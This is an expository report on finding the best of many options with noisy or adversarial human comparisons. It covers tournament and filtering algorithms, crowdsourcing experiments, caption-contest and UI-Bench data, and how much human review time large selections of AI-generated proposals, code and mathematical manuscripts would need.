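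If the best option is discarded in step 2, it lost to an option at most one unit worse. That option also eliminated everything more than one unit below itself, so all survivors are within two units of the best.

This procedure is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. Deterministic procedures can use fewer comparisons if a larger error is acceptable. An error of at most three units can be guaranteed with on the order of n^(6/5) comparisons, and no deterministic procedure can guarantee it with fewer than order n^(8/7). With only order n comparisons, the best possible guarantee is about log log n units. The lower bounds come from considering a judge who, whenever two options are close, prefers the one with fewer wins so far, so that it takes many comparisons overall for any option to accumulate many wins. An option is certain to be within two units of the best only if, for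 every other option, it has beaten that option or beaten a third one that did.

### How random choices help

Random choices reduce the number of comparisons needed, by an amount that depends on how the judge's wrong answers arise. Acharya and colleagues distinguish a non-adaptive case, where the answers to all close pairs are fixed before the first question, from an adaptive case, where an answer may depend on earlier questions. Both cases allow the most damaging answers possible, which is why the comparisons are called "adversarial".

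When the answers are fixed, a method called quick-select finds a near-best option with few comparisons. It picks one of the remaining options at random as the pivot, compares it with the rest, keeps those that beat it, and repeats until one is left. The result is always within two units of the best, for the same reason as before. Since each pair has one winner, a random pivot loses to half of the others on average, so the set shrinks quickly. The expected total is at most 2(n − 1) comparisons, or 2,046 for 1,024 options. The chance of needing more than eight comparisons per option is below 0.4%.

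A judge whose mistakes come from a fixed misreading will repeat them when a comparison is repeated. But quick-select shows the same pivot repeatedly, and a judge who grows tired of it may start to prefer whatever is new. If all the options are nearly equal and the pivot loses every time, each pass eliminates only the pivot, and the judge has to compare all 523,776 pairs.

Acharya and colleagues handle the adaptive case by combining quick-select with a knockout. If repeated pivots fail to shrink the set enough, the judge compares the remaining options in random pairs many times, and only options that win more than three quarters of their matches stay. This gives a two-unit guarantee with order n log(1/δ) comparisons, which answered a question Ajtai and colleagues had left open.

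| Procedure | Distance from the best | Comparisons | Bound for 1,024 options, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 units, always | n(n − 1)/2 | 523,776 |
| Deterministic elimination | 2 units, always | at most 2n^(3/2) | 65,536 |
| Quick-select, fixed answers | 2 units, always | at most 2(n − 1) on average | 2,046 |
| Knockout with saved options | 3 units, with probability 1 − δ | n plus a term of order log⁴ n | about 18 million |
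| Quick-select and knockout combined | 2 units, with probability 1 − δ | order n log(1/δ) | over 540,000 |

The last two procedures are the best for very large n, but for 1,024 options their proven bounds on the number of comparisons exceed the number of pairs. If the reviewer's answers might depend on earlier questions, the deterministic method is safer at this size.

The two simplest procedures, a plain knockout and a one-by-one scan, do badly here. A knockout can lose up to one unit per round, or ten units with 1,024 options, and its exact guarantee is unknown. The "saved options" in the table are random samples set aside in each round in case the best option loses to a close rival. The scan can do badly even in random order. Suppose there is one best option, about log n options a unit below it, about log² n a unit below those, and so on. Each level is so much larger than the one above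 that its last option probably comes later in the scan than the last option from the level above. If the judge prefers the worse option in every close pair, the scan's current winner will then drop one level at a time to the bottom.

A full ranking takes more comparisons in this model too. With fixed answers, Acharya and colleagues' method sorts to within two units in at most 2n ln n comparisons on average, or about 14,200 for 1,024 options. For adaptive answers, *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) gives a randomised method that sorts to within four units with order n log² n comparisons. Trevisan also cites a result by Gopi and colleagues for people who work in parallel. In d rounds, order d · n^(1+1/(2^d−1)) comparisons find an option within three units of the best with 90% probability. For three rounds, the exponent of n is 8/7.

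A two-unit guarantee is worth more when the judge's threshold is smaller. Suppose quality is normally distributed, so that the best of 1,000 options is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge notices differences of 0.3 standard deviations, the result is at least 2.64 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about four of the options reach. If the threshold is a full standard deviation, the guaranteed minimum drops to 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, which more than 100 options reach.

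### When different people judge the same pair

Asking a different person each time can restore the earlier bounds. If each reviewer's mistakes persist but are independent of everyone else's, fifteen reviewers give fifteen independent answers about a pair. The number of reviewers then limits the number of repetitions. The knockout with matches of 21, 29, 37 and so on up to 93 comparisons needs 93 reviewers for its final, though they can also judge the other matches.

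*Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) considers r people who each have a complete noisy ranking of n options. Recovering all the rankings takes at most order r · n log n comparisons. Finding the most likely combined order gets easier as r grows, because the exponent of n in the computing time falls towards 1.

Shared bias limits how much extra reviewers can help. In the earlier case where one pair in ten misleads most reviewers, the majority's error rate levels off at 10%, and the remaining errors are persistent. Accuracy in an experiment would therefore plateau. If the misleading pairs are scattered at random, the best of 1,024 options survives a ten-round knockout at most 35% of the time, however many people judge each match. In the three-option example, extra reviewers raise the ceiling from 56% to 84%, which is a large gain but cannot reach 95%.

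Misleading pairs probably cluster around particular proposals, because confident prose helps a proposal in every comparison. Braverman and Mossel note that their results do not need full independence, only that each answer has the required chance of being right whatever the other answers were. A bias towards particular proposals violates even this condition, since a proposal that has already beaten several better ones will probably beat the next one too.

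Suppose reviewers judge each proposal by its quality plus a shared bias that is unrelated to quality and has a quarter of its variance. Unlimited comparisons will find the proposal with the highest sum, which may not be the best one. Among 1,000 proposals, the winner's quality averages 3.24/√1.25, or 2.90, standard deviations above the mean. An unbiased judge would do as well on average by picking the best of about 320 random proposals. Adding reviewers with the same bias would not improve the result, but if the bias comes from writing style, rewriting every proposal in the same plain style might.

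## Experiments in which people compared options to find the best

One way to test whether judges share a bias is to ask many people about the same pair of options and see whether the majority becomes more accurate as more people answer. Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues did this in *The Importance of Being Expert*, using CrowdFlower, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Counting dots and pricing cars

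In one task, workers saw two pictures of 100 to 1,500 randomly placed dots and chose the one with fewer dots. In the other, they saw photos and basic details of two new cars and chose the more expensive one. Prices ranged from $14,000 to $130,000, and any two cars differed by at least $500. Each task used 50 options. The experimenters requested at least 21 answers for each of 105 pairs of pictures and 154 pairs of cars. To screen out careless workers, they mixed in questions with known answers and ignored anyone who got fewer than 70% right.

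Single workers were often wrong about the dots, but the majority's accuracy came very close to 100% as the number of workers rose to 21. The majority became that accurate about cars only when the prices were far apart. For cars within 20% of each other in price, the majority's accuracy levelled off at 60% to 70%.

Independent errors would not produce that plateau. If each of 21 judges is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 83% of the time, and adding more judges would raise this. A plateau at 60% means the crowd prefers the cheaper car in about four pairs out of ten, however many people vote. The exact level is uncertain because only 47 pairs of cars were this close in price.

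### Ordinary workers filter, experts decide

For tasks like the car prices, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues use the model in which a judge cannot reliably tell apart options that differ by less than some threshold. They add experts, who have a smaller threshold but cost more. Let u be the number of options, including the best itself, that an ordinary worker cannot tell from the best. The method has four steps:

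1. Divide the options into groups of 4u, and have ordinary workers judge all pairs within each group.
2. Drop every option that loses u or more of its comparisons.
3. Regroup the remaining options and repeat until fewer than 2u are left.
4. Have experts find the best of those.

The best option always survives the filter, because it can lose only to the u − 1 others that are close to it. At most about half of each group survives. If s options survive, the comparisons among them produce an average of (s − 1)/2 losses each. No survivor has more than u − 1 losses, so s is at most 2u − 1. The filter takes at most 4nu comparisons in total. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also proved that ordinary workers need at least nu/4 comparisons to eliminate half the options without risking the best one.

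For example, suppose quality is normally distributed among 1,000 proposals and ordinary workers notice only differences of at least one standard deviation. Then u is about 13, the filter takes up to 52,000 comparisons, and the experts receive at most 25 proposals, which form at most 300 pairs. This assumes that ordinary workers are always right about pairs that differ by more than the threshold. If they sometimes get those pairs wrong, the filter needs repeated comparisons.

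Anagnostopoulos and colleagues tried the method on 50 pictures and 50 cars, with u set to 5. The first round then has groups of 20, 20 and 10, with 425 pairs to judge, and an option in one of the larger groups must win at least 15 of its 19 comparisons to advance. CrowdFlower had no experts for these tasks, so the majority vote of seven ordinary workers was used instead. In a third task, the options were 50 Google results for a query about the best known algorithm for a computing problem, and researchers in that field served as the experts who made the final choice. The experimenters also ran the deterministic elimination method of Ajtai and colleagues with ordinary workers alone.

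| Task | Best option found by ordinary workers alone | Best option found after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest dots | 13 of 14 runs | 2 of 2, with seven-vote majorities |
| Most expensive car | 0 of 14 runs | 0 of 2, with seven-vote majorities |
| Best search result | 1 of 4 runs | both queries, with researchers deciding |

In both runs with dots, the nine pictures that passed the filter were the nine with the fewest dots. In both runs with cars, the most expensive one, a BMW at $123,985, passed the filter but lost in the final. A Chevrolet Corvette at $83,999, the eleventh most expensive car, won one of the finals. When ordinary workers did all the comparisons, they usually chose the fourth most expensive car. Someone who repeated the procedure to check its answer would therefore often have got the same wrong car, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

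Of the three tasks, judging search results is the closest to choosing among research proposals. The best result passed the filter for both queries, whether u was 6, 8 or 10, so workers who could seldom pick the best result could still keep it on a shortlist. The final round was a weaker test, because the researchers had themselves told the experimenters which algorithms were the best.

The evidence on larger sets comes from simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 options. Having ordinary workers filter the options before experts compared the rest gave results nearly as good as using experts alone, and much better than using ordinary workers alone. It saved money on average only when an expert's comparison cost at least ten times as much as an ordinary worker's. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues point out that the savings could be far greater if a machine-learning system does the filtering and a person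 acts as the expert.

The filter can discard the best option if the person sets u too low. In the simulations, the best option survived in 99% of runs when u was set to 80% of its true value, in 82% when it was set to half, and in 38% when it was set to a fifth. Setting u too high only adds comparisons.

### Recognising a right answer

People may recognise a right answer even when they cannot produce one. In *When Majority Voting Fails*, Sun and Dance (2012) paid CrowdFlower workers to translate five Chinese idioms into English, with thirty workers per idiom. For each idiom, more than 85% of the translations were wrong, including the most common one.

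For one idiom, Sun and Dance then had workers compare six distinct translations two at a time, using two procedures. In elimination selection, a translation left the pool after 16 losses, and the right one won after 91 comparisons. The other five account for 80 of the losses, so the winner lost 11 times. That is about 15 comparisons per option, the same as for the knockout with rising leads at p = 0.3, but a single run is not enough to estimate the failure probability. In tournament selection, the experimenters repeatedly drew two translations at random and copied the one a worker preferred into a new pool, until that pool had 30 entries. They then built the next pool from it in the same way. The right translation was clearly ahead within five rounds, or 150 comparisons.

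Sun and Dance also collected 1,273 judgments on this idiom and three puzzles, each with six possible answers. Workers saw two, three or four answers at a time and picked the best. Under a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the two-way judgments, the right translation beats its closest rival about 63% of the time.

Workers did less well on the puzzles. Their favourite was the right answer in only 5 of the 12 combinations of four tasks and three display sizes. In one puzzle, a chicken and a half can lay an egg and a half in a day and a half, and the solver must work out how long two chickens take to lay 32 eggs. Workers favoured a wrong answer at every display size, and under the fitted model it beats the right one in 71% of paired comparisons. When workers tend to prefer a wrong answer, more comparisons make it more certain that the wrong answer wins.

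Sun and Dance compared display sizes by simulating their procedures with choice probabilities estimated from these judgments. For the same number of questions, four-way comparisons produced fewer errors than two-way ones. However, each four-way question requires more reading, which could cancel this advantage when the proposals are long.

The number of options shown at once also affected which answer people preferred. For the idiom, workers favoured the right translation when they saw two or four options, but a wrong one when they saw three. No single Bradley-Terry model fitted all three display sizes for the idiom or for two of the puzzles. Someone who plans to show reviewers four proposals at a time therefore can't rely on error rates measured on pairs.

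### How often people were wrong

Error rates vary widely between tasks. *Crowdsourced Top-k Algorithms* (Zhang, Li and Feng, 2016) evaluated more than twenty methods, using judgments collected on four sets of options. Three workers who had passed a qualification test judged each pair, and the majority decided. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a single worker was wrong, assuming errors were independent and equally likely on every pair.

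| Question | Options | Pairs | Majority of three wrong | One worker wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which image is clearer? | 100 | 4,950 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Which picture shows more people? | 39 | 741 | 11.6% | 21% |
| Which person is younger? | 50 | 1,225 | 14.8% | 24% |
| Which historical event came first? | 100 | 4,950 | 23.4% | 31% |

The p = 0.3 used in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for a hard factual question, though the estimate for historical events would drop to 23% if the three workers always made the same mistakes.

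These rates are averages over all pairs, so the error rate is probably higher in the later rounds of a tournament, where people compare close options.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 options to test how well different methods recover the top ten from randomly chosen pairs. The smallest number of pairs they tried was 10% of the total, or 49,950. When the simulated worker was right 60% of the time, most methods recovered fewer than six of the top ten. The methods that repeatedly discard low-scoring options and rescore the rest were among the best. Random pairs are inefficient here because only about 2% of them include a top-ten option. A knockout avoids this waste because it soon stops comparing poor options.

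### Choosing the next comparison

Anyone designing a tournament must decide, among other things, how many options meet in a match and how many people judge it. Venetis, Garcia-Molina and colleagues (2012) studied tournaments in *Max algorithms in crowdsourcing environments*. According to Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, the method starts from a model of how people err and a fixed budget, and uses a computer search to find the settings that suit them best. The result depends on the error model being right, just as the knockout with rising leads depends on knowing p.

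Missing answers also disrupt a planned tournament. *So Who Won?*, by Guo, Parameswaran and Garcia-Molina, gives the example of a tournament with eight options in which only two of the four first-round matches have results after ten minutes. The organiser can wait, or have the two known winners play each other. Guo and colleagues therefore study how to pick the most likely winner from the answers that have arrived, and which pairs to ask about next.

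Their example has four options, A, B, C and D, and ten answers:

- B beat A twice.
- C beat B twice and lost to B once.
- D beat B three times.
- C and D beat each other once.

Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.75, independently of the others. For each of the 24 possible orders, we can calculate the probability of getting these ten answers. The chance that D is the best is the sum of these probabilities for the orders with D first, divided by the sum for all 24. This gives 54% for D, 36% for C, about 7% for A and 2% for B. A is more likely than B to be the best, even though B beat A twice, because A has lost only to B, while B has lost five comparisons to C and D. An option with few comparisons can therefore still have a plausible chance of being the best, even if it lost all of them.

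The number of orders grows as n!, so this calculation soon becomes impossible. Guo and colleagues proved that finding the likeliest winner is NP-hard, which means no known method is both exact and fast for every large set. They proposed several approximate scores instead. When few answers are available, the best score is an adaptation of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It gives more weight to a win over an option with a high score.

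Choosing the best additional comparisons is NP-hard as well. Guo and colleagues suggest four simple rules, each of which starts by ranking the options on their current scores. If the person can afford six more comparisons, the rules work as follows:

| Rule | The six comparisons |
|---|---|
| Max | The leader against each of the next six options |
| Group | First against second, third against fourth, and so on down to twelfth |
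| Greedy | The six pairs whose two scores have the largest product |
| Complete | All six pairs among the top four |

The Group rule resembles a knockout round that pairs options next to each other in the ranking. The Max rule resembles the filter that compares every option with one strong opponent. The Max rule would work badly if the leader ranked first because of a few lucky answers, since all six comparisons would involve that option. The rules can handle missing answers, but they don't come with a guarantee that a given number of comparisons is enough.

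### Scoring options one at a time

Reviewers often score each proposal separately instead of comparing proposals in pairs. Nordio, Tarable and colleagues (2015), in *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring*, argue that scoring can take fewer judgments than comparing pairs. They base this on a mathematical model and simulations, with no human judges.

As in the simplest case of Thurstone's law, judges form noisy impressions of quality, here with standard deviation σ. A judge who scores an option reports the impression itself, while a judge who compares two options reports only which impression is higher. Suppose the options differ in quality by d, and W judges assess both. If the person averages the scores and picks the higher average, the probability of picking the worse option is

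$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{W}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With comparisons and a majority vote, the error for close options and many judges is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{d\sqrt{W}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

To reach the same error, a majority vote needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many judges as a method in which each judge scores both options. If a single comparison is right 70% of the time, ten judges who score both options bring the error just below 5%, while a majority vote takes fifteen.

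The advantage of scores over votes grows with more options. In a small tournament with four options, the person can reuse first-round scores to help compare the two winners, while first-round votes contain no information about which winner is better. The procedure of Nordio and colleagues works in rounds and requests more scores only for options that still have a reasonable chance of being the best.

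All this assumes that people are equally accurate when they score and when they compare. Seeing two proposals side by side may reveal differences a reader would otherwise miss. If seeing them together makes a judge's impressions more than about 20% less noisy, comparing close options takes fewer judges than scoring them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings were usually less accurate than comparisons, and note that workers find comparisons easier.

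Scores also depend on how generous the judge is. This doesn't matter if every judge scores every option, because a generous judge then raises all the scores equally. But nobody will score 1,000 proposals, so the organiser has to estimate each judge's generosity and subtract it, which requires many scores from each judge. Comparisons avoid this problem, as well as the ties that arise on a scale of three or five points. In simulations by Nordio and colleagues, a scale needed a few tens of carefully placed levels to do nearly as well as exact scores.

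For large sets, sorting options into categories and then comparing only those in the top category may work better than either method alone. Zhang and colleagues also had three workers assign each option to one of five categories, such as an age range. For the 100 historical events, this took 300 judgments, compared with 14,850 for three judgments on every pair, and the majority chose the right category for 89.4% of events. If the categories were equally full, the top one would hold 20 events, and having three workers compare each of the 190 pairs would take another 570 judgments. But there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the best option would be put in the wrong category and left out of the comparisons. Keeping the top two categories would reduce this risk.

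### Procedures that rely on known answers

Most of these tasks had a correct answer that the experimenters could look up, which let them measure how often people found the best option. But some of the procedures don't work without known answers.

The two-class method needs an estimate of u. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues propose a training set whose best option is known. A worker compares that option with all the others, and the organiser counts the mistakes. If the training set has m options, the full set has n, and workers err with probability q on pairs too close to distinguish, the estimate is at least

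$$\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{2 \times \text{mistakes}}{q}.$$

The factor of 2 guards against an unusually low number of mistakes. With 50 training options, 1,000 options in the full set and q = 0.4, a single mistake gives an estimate of at least 100. This limits the filter to 400,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair once takes 499,500. Two mistakes double the estimate, which raises the limit above the number of pairs. A small training set is therefore of little use for a large selection, even when its best option is known.

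Even a small training set seems hard to get for research proposals, because funders know how some past projects turned out but not what the rejected ones would have achieved. The questions used to screen out careless workers pose a similar problem. An organiser could include a few incoherent proposals to catch reviewers who aren't reading, but a reviewer who passes may still be no better than chance at choosing between two good proposals.

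## The human time that large selections take

*The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest is a very large selection with no known right answer. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, readers send in suggestions, and other readers rate them online. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published the records of 365 contests. The average contest drew 6,044 captions and 778,586 ratings, or about 129 ratings per caption.

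### Rating six thousand captions a week

Nearly all of these judgments are about one caption at a time. The reader rates it as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, according to *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025). NEXT, software from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, selects which caption to show. According to NEXT's *Crowdsourcing interface*, most contests choose captions adaptively, because one that has received only bad ratings is probably not the funniest.

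NEXT keeps a range for each caption that very probably contains its true average score and narrows as ratings come in. It favours captions whose ranges have the highest upper ends, since these either are good or have scores that are still uncertain. Later contests use a refinement by Tánczos, Nowak and Mankoff, from *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*. The refined ranges stay valid however often the software checks them, like the open-ended test for a single pair.

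The best 5% of captions receive 821 ratings each on average, and the bottom half receive about 85. Giving every caption 821 ratings would take almost five million ratings, more than six times the actual number. The few captions in serious contention get between 1,000 and 5,000 ratings each, according to Zhang, Jain and colleagues.

Even with this saving, a week's ratings would take about 2,160 hours at ten seconds per rating, equivalent to 54 people each working a 40-hour week. The number of people who share the work is unknown, because NEXT assigns a new participant number each time someone opens the page.

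Suppose individual ratings of a caption have a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the three-point scale. Then the average of 85 ratings is usually within 0.15 points of the true value, which is close enough to drop a weak caption. Collecting 5,000 ratings for each of two leading captions is enough to distinguish them if they differ by more than about 0.03 points. The magazine's editors pick the three finalists, so the crowd's favourite doesn't automatically win.

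In contests 508 and 509, NEXT also asked for comparisons. Readers rated single captions for the first part of the week, then saw only the top 25 and were sometimes asked which of two captions was funnier. Little work was left by then, because most of the effort had gone into reducing thousands of captions to 25. For 25 options the lower bound is about 480 comparisons even at p = 0.4, or an hour and twenty minutes at ten seconds each.

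### Three hundred websites in sets of ten

Expert judges are much harder to recruit than people who enjoy cartoons. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) gave 30 written briefs to ten AI tools that build websites and apps, which produced 300 sites. They then showed pairs of sites for the same brief to 194 designers, web developers, researchers and other professionals. The experts had to view both pages in full, without knowing which tools had made them, and say which they would be more likely to deliver to a client. Jung and colleagues suggested 60 votes per expert but received an average of 21, for a total of 4,075.

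A tool called Orchids came first, winning 67.5% of its matches, and Figma Make came second with 57.1%. The published 95% intervals for their ratings overlap (26.6 to 33.6 for Orchids and 24.1 to 30.8 for Figma Make), but they look too wide. Each tool's rating is an average over 30 briefs, and the rating for each brief starts with an uncertainty of 8.33. If the briefs are independent, the average rating has an uncertainty of 8.33/√30, or 1.52, before anyone votes. The published uncertainty for Orchids after all the votes is higher, at 1.77, so it probably describes a typical single brief instead of the average.

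The lead looks clearer in the win rates. The top two tools are 10.4 percentage points apart, while chance alone would typically move each tool's win rate by 1.7 points over its roughly 815 matches. This estimate assumes that the votes are independent and the opponents equally strong, which is only roughly true. Figma Make was also at a disadvantage because it accepts at most 500 characters, so it was given shortened briefs.

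A client with one brief would choose among only ten of the 300 sites, and each brief received about 136 votes. That is close to the 130 or so that a knockout with rising leads would need to find the best of ten at p = 0.3. UI-Bench is therefore closer to 30 small selections than to one large one, but it still took nearly 200 professionals.

### How long a comparison takes

Published averages for the time per comparison are hard to find. NEXT logs a response time for every answer and allows for network delay, so anyone could calculate the average for captions from its public data. Reading speed gives a rough estimate for proposals and other text. At 240 words a minute, a person can read two 20-word captions in ten seconds, two 120-word summaries in one minute, and two 1,200-word proposals in ten minutes. Two images might also take ten seconds. Code can take much longer than its length suggests,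 because the reader has to work out what it does.

These assumed times cover only reading, not thought, and may be far too short for technical work. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills, a physics theory, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. At two minutes a page, one person would need 38 hours to read it once.

### When disagreement looks like error

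Caption records also suggest how often people pick the "wrong" option. Zhang, Jain and colleagues found that crowd workers who compared two captions agreed with the contest's ranking about 61% of the time. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* tested pairs in which one caption came from the top ten and the other from around rank 1,000. Its model agreed with the ranking on 82.4% of pairs, reportedly matching the best human experts. Taken at face value, these figures would put p near 0.4 for ordinary readers and near 0.2 for experts.

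But a reader who prefers the lower-ranked caption may have a different sense of humour. The contest's ranking averages many people's tastes, and nobody can look up which caption is funnier. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) rules out treating crowd ratings of humour as the truth and uses the editors' picks as its standard. UI-Bench has the same problem. Orchids lost 32.5% of its matches, but some of those votes must reflect differences in taste, and on some briefs it presumably built the worse site.

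The distinction can greatly change the number of comparisons needed. Suppose 70% of readers share one ranking of 1,000 captions, the other 30% hold exactly the reverse, and nobody contradicts their own ranking. An editor who wants her own favourite makes no errors and needs 999 comparisons, or about 17 hours at one minute each. Someone who wants the majority's favourite, and asks a randomly chosen reader each time, gets the minority's answer 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and needs at least 79 hours.

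How often people agree with each other is therefore a poor estimate of how often one person errs when choosing for herself. To estimate her error rate, one could ask her about the same pairs again after she has forgotten them. This would show how often she contradicts herself, but not which errors she makes consistently.

### The lower bound in hours

The table converts the lower bound by Zhu and colleagues into the hours of judging needed for a 95% chance of finding the best option, if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair.

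| Time per comparison | Error rate p | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options | 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 | 0.05 h | 0.5 h | 5.4 h | 54 h |
| 10 seconds | 0.3 | 0.1 h | 1.3 h | 13 h | 132 h |
| 10 seconds | 0.4 | 0.5 h | 5.5 h | 55 h | 551 h |
| 1 minute | 0.2 | 0.3 h | 3.2 h | 32 h | 322 h |
| 1 minute | 0.3 | 0.7 h | 7.8 h | 79 h | 791 h |
| 1 minute | 0.4 | 3.0 h | 33 h | 330 h | 3,307 h |
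| 10 minutes | 0.2 | 2.9 h | 32 h | 322 h | 3,225 h |
| 10 minutes | 0.3 | 7.1 h | 78 h | 791 h | 7,914 h |
| 10 minutes | 0.4 | 30 h | 327 h | 3,304 h | 33,075 h |

At p = 0.3 and one minute per comparison, 1,000 options need at least 79 hours, or about ten working days. An eight-hour day is enough to eliminate about 101 options, or about ten if each comparison takes ten minutes.

Raising the error rate from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the hours by ten. An expert who errs 20% of the time is therefore worth up to ten times the hourly rate of an ordinary reader who errs 40% of the time, provided they work at the same speed. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues found a similar threshold for their mixed team of ordinary workers and experts.

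Known procedures take longer than the minimum. For 1,024 options at p = 0.3 and one minute per comparison, the knockout with rising leads takes 252 hours, about three times the minimum. That is 31 working days for one person.

For long proposals, the choice of procedure also affects how much people have to read. A judge who compares 50 proposals with the same yardstick proposal has to read 51 texts, while one who compares 50 unrelated pairs has to read 100. The sample-and-filter procedure for 1,024 options makes about 10,600 of its 13,500 comparisons against a single yardstick. At five minutes per proposal, it would take 2,250 hours if judges read both texts every time, but around 1,370 if they remember the yardstick. The plain knockout needs a similar number of comparisons but takes about 2,500 hours.

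However, a judge who underrates the yardstick will let too many proposals through, and her mistakes on different proposals will be correlated. Using several judges for each proposal reduces this problem, unless they share a bias.

### Is human attention the bottleneck?

Some researchers argue that the time people have to judge options, rather than the supply of options, now limits what they can choose from. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, conclude that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck in software once AI makes code easy to write. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, makes a similar argument about research papers. One author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle. Kostakos expects that AI systems will eventually both write and review the papers.

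Kostakos argues that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which worked tolerably well while good writing took effort. Now that every manuscript can be fluent, a reviewer can no longer rule out a weak paper after half a page. If he is right, AI systems have increased both the number of options and the time it takes to recognise each bad one.

The more optimistic view, held most clearly by the people who built the NEXT system, is that a well-designed procedure can make large selections manageable. PyVideo's *NEXT*, a description of a talk about the system, says that crowdsourcing often requires more responses than anyone can easily collect, and proposes adaptive sampling to reduce the number. For AI-generated proposals, the support for this view is mainly mathematical. Time can be saved by eliminating weak options quickly, sharing the work, or accepting a near-best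 option.

Quick elimination can save a lot of time if most options are plainly bad. At one minute per comparison, the earlier rough counts for 1,000 options come to 33 hours if only nine rivals are close to the best and 615 hours if all of them are, or several times more if the gaps are unknown. If fluent writing hides the weak proposals, as Kostakos fears, the time needed rises from the first figure towards the second.

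Sharing the work among more judges shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours. A hundred judges could each make 151 of the knockout's 15,100 comparisons in two and a half hours. A caption contest can attract that many people because rating jokes takes seconds and is fun. UI-Bench had willing professionals, but they cast only a third of the votes it suggested. Few people may be able to tell a good research proposal from a bad one, and they have other work to do.

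Aiming for a near-best option instead of the best makes the most difference to the human time, especially for large sets. The table assumes p = 0.3 and at least a 95% chance of success. Both sampling plans draw options at random, then run a knockout among them with rising leads.

| Goal | Comparisons | At 1 minute each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 | 15,100 | 252 h | 2,517 h |
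| One of the top 1%, from a set of any size | 5,600 | 93 h | 933 h |
| One of the top 10%, from a set of any size | 530 | 9 h | 88 h |

So someone choosing among short summaries can find a top-10% option in little more than a day, even if an AI system has supplied a million of them. If the options are proposals that take ten minutes to compare, one person needs eleven working days to find a top-10% option and more than five months to find a top-1% option. Which of the two views is right therefore depends more on the time per comparison than on the number of options. The optimists seem to be right about short texts and images, but attention remains scarce for long or technical proposals unless the person has many qualified judges or modest aims.

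This assumes that the person can tell how good the sample is overall. A proposal in the top 10% of a poor set may still not deserve funding, and no number of comparisons within the set would show that.

### Code review at one company

The company that He and colleagues studied had several hundred engineers and didn't limit their spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally read before the code goes into use. The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

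The volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers reached only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a picture that the percentages hide:

| Per 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
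|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The number of comments grew only about as fast as the pool of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

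This fits the view that careful attention is scarce and does not grow with output. It is less clear whether the thinner review did harm. The share of changes the company later had to reverse stayed about the same, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of the same size. This elapsed time includes nights and other tasks, so it doesn't measure the time per judgment.

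The case is weak evidence about whether people could pick the best of many options. The company wanted all the good pull requests and merged between 85% and 91% of them, so there was almost nothing to eliminate. Accepting a near-best change also makes no sense when the alternatives fix different problems. A reviewer has to judge whether a particular change is correct, and a correct change could still lose a comparison with another one.

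### Seven hundred mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

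Human readers are far slower. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that Constantin Kogler, a mathematician in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof that another OpenAI model had found. At that rate, the 372 families would take 7,440 person-days, or about 30 people working for a year. This estimate rests on one proof and includes time spent rewriting it, but even a tenth of that effort would be more than most fields could spare at short notice. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists volume among the main worries about the release.

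Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

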